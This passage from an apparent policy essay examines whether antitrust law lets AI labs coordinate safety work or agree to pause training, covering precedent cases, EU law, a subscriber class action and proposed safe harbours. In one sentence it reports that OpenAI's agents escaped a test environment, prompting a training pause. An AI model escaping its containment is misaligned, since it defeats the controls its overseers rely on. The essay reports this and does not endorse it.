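| Coordinated pause | Labs agree to stop training stronger models | Possibly per se | No trigger, no time limit and no outside judge |

Joint testing is legally riskier when a lab tests a rival's unreleased model, because the tester may learn how close the rival is to a launch. Limiting who can join a coalition can also create legal risk. Madhavi Singh warns in ProMarket, a competition policy site, that Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies early use of Anthropic's Mythos model, could count as a joint refusal to deal with outsiders. Google could use the model to secure its browser and CrowdStrike also had access, while smaller browser makers and security firms were left out. Anthropic has since widened access, which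 weakens the objection. The exclusion is also harder to call a conspiracy if Anthropic alone decided who could use its own product.

Safety standards have a worse antitrust history than research. In the early 1980s, American makers of steel electrical conduit learned that a fire safety association might approve plastic conduit in its model code. They recruited people to join the association and vote against plastic, which lost by four votes. In 1988, the Supreme Court let a verdict against them stand. One of the anonymous experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposes a general antitrust exemption partly because industries have often used safety to justify standards that restrict competition.

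Cooperation on research can also turn into an agreement about timing. In the 1950s American carmakers agreed to share patents on devices that reduce exhaust pollution. In 1969 the Justice Department accused them of using this agreement to delay the devices, partly by agreeing to install them on a common date. The companies settled without admitting the charge. A coalition of AI labs that shared a safety technique and then agreed when to adopt it would invite the same suspicion.

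### Safety as a defence

In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an argument much like the one labs would have to make for a pause. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to careless designs and endanger the public. The Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition serves customers, so an industry could not defend itself by arguing that competition was too dangerous in its own case.

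*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) concludes that labs could therefore lose even under the rule of reason. One of the Chamber's experts thinks the ruling may stop agencies from weighing safety against competition at all, and adds that weighing safety would allow agencies to weigh any other social aim a government favoured.

Safety can still matter when it improves competition. A shared test lets a hospital compare two models before buying one, which is an ordinary benefit to customers. Labs might also argue that nobody will buy powerful agents without some joint limits. The nearest precedent for that argument is a 1984 case about televised college football. The Supreme Court used the rule of reason because teams can't play each other without common rules, but it struck down the limit on how many games could appear on television.

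Felstead sees some merit in treating AI differently, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought the product. Although this is the best moral argument for a pause, it is the weakest part of the legal defence because it doesn't describe a benefit to competition. A judge who accepted it would have to explain why the engineers' case didn't apply.

### European Union law

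Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, expressly including those that limit "technical development". Companies can defend an agreement if it improves production or promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

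Two European decisions show how competition law might apply to an agreement between AI labs to slow down. In 1999 the European Commission allowed washing machine makers to agree to stop producing their least efficient models, partly because lower energy use benefited society. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. European law is therefore somewhat more open than American law to an agreement that removes the worst products, but a pause would also hold back the best ones, at least for a time. An exemption from American antitrust law would not protect the labs in Europe.

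### How a coordinated pause would work

The most developed plan, *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, ties a pause to test results. Suppose labs A, B and C take part, and tests show that A's newest model can break into computer networks unaided.

1. **Testing.** Evaluators test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, and A's model fails.
2. **Individual pause.** A stops training and fine-tuning the model, stops work on similar ones and holds back related research.
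3. **Coordinated pause.** B and C learn of the failure. They also stop developing and releasing similar models and hold back related research.
4. **Investigation.** Researchers study the capability, and the labs put safeguards in place.
5. **Resumption.** Each lab starts again only when it meets agreed safety thresholds.

The third step distinguishes this from a lab's private safety policy. If A paused alone, B and C could overtake it, perhaps with equally dangerous models. But A is also likely to be the leader, since the most capable model will often be the first to fail such a test. A joint pause would then protect A's lead, and B may suspect that this was its purpose. The labs also have to decide which models are "similar" enough to stop.

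Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ in what binds the labs. The last column gives Felstead's view of the antitrust risk.

| Version | What makes a lab pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Its own decision, under public pressure | Little, because the labs have no agreement |
| Mutual auditor | A separate contract between each lab and the same auditor | Some, but the labs have a possible defence |
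| Pausing agreement | A contract among the labs | High, with a risk of per se treatment |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation | None for obeying it |

A company can pause training without its rivals' consent. OpenAI did so for the second time in September 2026, after its agents had again escaped a test environment. But a voluntary pause does not oblige other companies to follow.

The mutual auditor is meant to have the effect of a joint agreement without one. Lab A promises the auditor that it will pause if B's model fails, and B makes a matching promise about A's. An independent auditor and objective tests would help the labs argue for the rule of reason. But separate contracts don't rule out a conspiracy. In a 1939 case, the manager of a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight, and asked each to impose the same restrictions on other cinemas.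 The Supreme Court accepted that the distributors had conspired, although no one had shown that they discussed the plan with one another. Each knew that the others had received the same proposal, and the plan would work only if they all went along. Labs that signed up with a mutual auditor would be in much the same position.

### Why a credible pause is easy to prove

In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published an essay on AI systems that could design their own successors. Felstead reports that Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. In its view, a meaningful pause would need several well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped. The labs would also have to agree on what starts and ends the pause and who decides disputes.

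Those conditions make sense in an assurance game, where each lab will cooperate if it is confident enough that the others will. They also give a plaintiff evidence. The signed commitment is a contract, notices of failed tests show that the rivals communicated, inspection records show that each knew what the others were doing, and a penalty for cheating shows that the promise was binding. Felstead calls this the real quagmire. A vaguer pause would leave less evidence, but it would also give the labs less reason to trust one another.

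The opposite extreme is an appeal with no commitments. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking all labs to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused.

A lab might instead announce that it will stop if its rivals do, and wait for matching announcements, but this also carries legal risk. In 2004 the head of Valassis, an American company that printed advertising inserts, used a conference call with investors to set out terms on which his firm would end a price war. The FTC treated this as an illegal invitation to collude under a separate law that applies even if the rival doesn't accept, and the company settled in 2006. Anthropic's statement concerned safety rather than prices, but its structure is similar.

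### Two public commitments

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

According to Felstead, a promise merely to stop competing might count as OpenAI's own decision. Assisting a rival is different because the rival would have to accept the help, which would create an agreement between the two companies. He still treated the clause as part of the charter in 2025, and OpenAI has announced no agreement under it. It may never have to, because the charter doesn't define a value-aligned project or name anyone who would decide that one was close, so OpenAI can always maintain that the condition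 hasn't been met. Rivals therefore can't plan around the pledge, although it gives some indication of the company's early ideals.

Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes three steps:

- Labs should let outside evaluators work inside them.
- The industry should coordinate the pace of progress.
- Countries should cooperate, eventually including China.

A lab can take the first step alone, as Anthropic and OpenAI have since begun to do, and the third is mostly a matter for governments. The second raises a problem under Section 1, which Amodei recognized. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), he wrote that the government should mediate talks between labs or at least make them possible. It would not need to take part, but it would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of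 safety conversations".

A waiver for conversations would solve only part of the problem. Labs could compare test results and discuss a possible pause, but a promise to pause would still be an agreement to restrict output. The executive branch also can't exempt anyone from the Sherman Act. It can promise not to sue, but customers and states could still sue. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that oil companies could not excuse price fixing by showing that federal officials had known about it and gone along with it. For the same reason, the White House Accord would not by itself protect an agreement its signatories reached at their meetings.

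### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after the essay appeared, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They claim the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that the alleged agreement was public.

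The main evidence is therefore public. Amodei published his essay on 12 September, and Sam Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed his proposals the same day. The plaintiffs argue that chief rivals harm consumers when they agree to progress more slowly than they would under competition. The plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption, since courts generally protect such requests.

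The 1939 cinema case helps the plaintiffs because it shows that a proposal made to several rivals and accepted by each can amount to a conspiracy. But the film distributors received specific terms and carried them out. The reported statements of 12 September don't specify how much slower the labs would go, which models they would hold back or when they would begin, and agreeing with an opinion is not the same as promising to act on it. The subscribers also have to show that they lost something, but Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* noted in November that Anthropic was still developing more advanced systems.

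None of the four companies had commented when Fortune reported the case. The clearest response since then has come from SpaceXAI, which tried to split off the claims against it and invoked arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides a dispute instead of a court. The plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October, according to *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that the judge had refused to let the company separate itself from the case. In early December the case was still at this preliminary stage, and no ruling had been reported on whether the companies had made an agreement or broken the law.

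Labs also face a lawsuit for going too fast. In November four non-profits, including Public Citizen, asked a state court in San Francisco to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or releasing new models. The non-profits rely on California's unfair competition law and claim that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's computers. If the non-profits won, the companies would have to stop, and they would not be conspiring by obeying the court order.

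### A coalition that closed before the ruling

A weak legal case can still end a coalition. In 2019 the World Federation of Advertisers set up the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) to help brands keep their advertisements away from harmful content. GARM wrote common definitions of such content, which members could use when deciding where to advertise. In July 2024 a committee of the US House of Representatives accused GARM of organising boycotts. On 6 August Elon Musk's company X sued the federation and several advertisers, claiming they had conspired to withhold billions of dollars in advertising.

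Two days later the federation announced that it was closing GARM. It denied breaking the law but said the allegations had drained its resources. In March 2026, 19 months after GARM closed, a federal judge in Texas dismissed the lawsuit against the federation and the advertisers because X had not shown the kind of injury that antitrust law covers.

AI labs can afford better lawyers than GARM could, so legal fees alone are unlikely to close the Frontier Model Forum. But a voluntary coalition depends on each member's willingness to stay. If one lab's lawyers advise it to skip meetings until a case is over, the others won't get its warnings during that time. Even before it stops attending, a lab may quietly share less as soon as someone sues.

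### The dispute over a waiver

In reply to Amodei, OpenAI's Altman welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but wrote that labs could begin work to give the public confidence without waiting for an exemption or new legislation. He is probably right about outside evaluators, joint research and most warnings. His reply doesn't settle whether labs could lawfully agree on a slower pace.

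The industry has also asked for more than Amodei's narrow waiver. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported on 7 October that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The administration's term, "moat-digging", is business slang for keeping competitors out, and in using it the administration repeated the charge that large labs use safety to exclude small ones. President Trump had already dismissed the calls for a slowdown and, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax".

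PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports doubts beyond the administration, among lawmakers and smaller technology companies. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse, although they accept that safety talks need some structure until Washington acts. Most of the Chamber's experts also rejected an exemption. One preferred direct regulation, arguing that the large developers had already shown they would not put safety first on their own. Another feared that Congress would write rules that new technology would soon make obsolete. The Chamber is a business lobby and doesn't say how many experts it asked, but the experts' reasons go beyond hostility to the labs.

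### Possible safe harbours

A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects a defined kind of cooperation from liability. The table compares the main American candidates.

| Tool | Protection | Would it cover a pause? |
|---|---|---|
| Agency guidelines | Show how federal agencies will judge cooperation | Only if new guidelines addressed it |
| Business review letter | States whether the Justice Department intends to sue over one plan | Possible but unlikely |
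| Research and standards law | Rule of reason, and single instead of triple damages | No, without an amendment |
| Year 2000 disclosure law | Temporary exemption for work on one problem | No, and it has expired |
| Cybersecurity sharing law | Exemption for exchanging threat information and help | No |
| Banks and Schiff bill | Proposed protection for work on AI threats | Probably not |

The quickest remedy is new guidance from the antitrust agencies. In 2000 the Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines on cooperation between competitors, with "safety zones" in which they would normally not object. One zone covered partners with a combined market share of 20% or less, and another covered joint research if at least three independent efforts could match it. Leading labs working together would often fail both conditions. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. Singh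 writes that they opened a joint inquiry into new ones in February 2026, and Felstead notes that several respondents asked them to protect safety work by AI labs. In mid-November many of the Chamber's experts were still asking for guidance. New guidelines could explain when the agencies would apply the rule of reason to a pause, but they would not bind courts, states or private plaintiffs, and a later administration could withdraw them.

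A *business review letter* is more specific. Companies describe a plan to the Justice Department, which replies that it doesn't intend to sue, that it may sue, or that it won't give a view. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the department quickly cleared several plans by medical suppliers to produce and distribute protective equipment together. Singh suggests the department could review Project Glasswing in the same way, looking at how long access stays exclusive and whether partners use the model only for security. A letter would suit a shared testing programme or an exchange of warnings, but it is less promising for a pause, because a lab that asked and got a refusal would be worse off than if it had never asked.

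The National Cooperative Research and Production Act began in 1984 as a law on joint research, and Congress later extended it to production and standards organisations. It requires courts to judge covered work under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the government, a plaintiff who wins can recover only the actual loss, which in the earlier example would cut the award from $360 million to $120 million. A plaintiff who loses may also have to pay the partners' legal fees. Shared red teaming and common benchmarks would probably qualify. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict how members market or distribute their products, so it would not protect a pause. Felstead proposes an exception for pauses that have a narrow safety trigger, a time limit and a transparent process that others can review.

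Congress went further for the Year 2000 problem, when many computers recorded years with two digits and might have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Firms hesitated to tell one another which products would fail. A law of October 1998 protected honest statements about readiness and exempted cooperation on the problem from antitrust law until July 2001. The law is a good model for a temporary coalition because it covered one problem and the exemption ended soon after the problem did. But the exemption didn't cover agreements to fix prices or output, divide markets or boycott anyone.

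The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share signs of a cyberattack, share defensive measures and help each other without breaking antitrust law. It applies more clearly to a warning about a break-in than to a warning that a model can provide dangerous information about biological viruses. Congress let the law lapse at the end of September 2025, revived it that November, and early in 2026 extended it only until 30 September 2026. A lab that wants to rely on it now has to check whether Congress has renewed it again.

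Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, want to build on that law with their Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which dates from July 2026. Supporters quoted by the Office of Senator Banks (2026) say it would let labs work together on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, on loss of control and on foreign adversaries. They mention sharing threat intelligence and developing standards and benchmarks, but not slowing down. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year. The Congressional Record also lists an amendment to that bill from Schiff and Banks. In November the Chamber's experts were still discussing an exemption as something Congress might enact.

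An earlier draft from the Law Reform Institute would exempt the exchange of "information or assistance" to prevent, investigate or mitigate a risk from a frontier model. Sharing a jailbreak with a rival would clearly qualify. A lab might argue that stopping its own training run also assists the others, but a court could easily disagree. The institute also proposed letting the agencies ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct that the exemption would otherwise allow. If Congress wants to permit a pause, it should say so explicitly and define what starts and ends the pause.

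Congress could also let the government order a pause. The Frontier Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A lab that stopped under such an order would be obeying the law rather than conspiring with its rivals, and an American competitor could not legally ignore the same order. But the secretary would need enough technical knowledge to recognise the danger in time, and labs in other countries could carry on.
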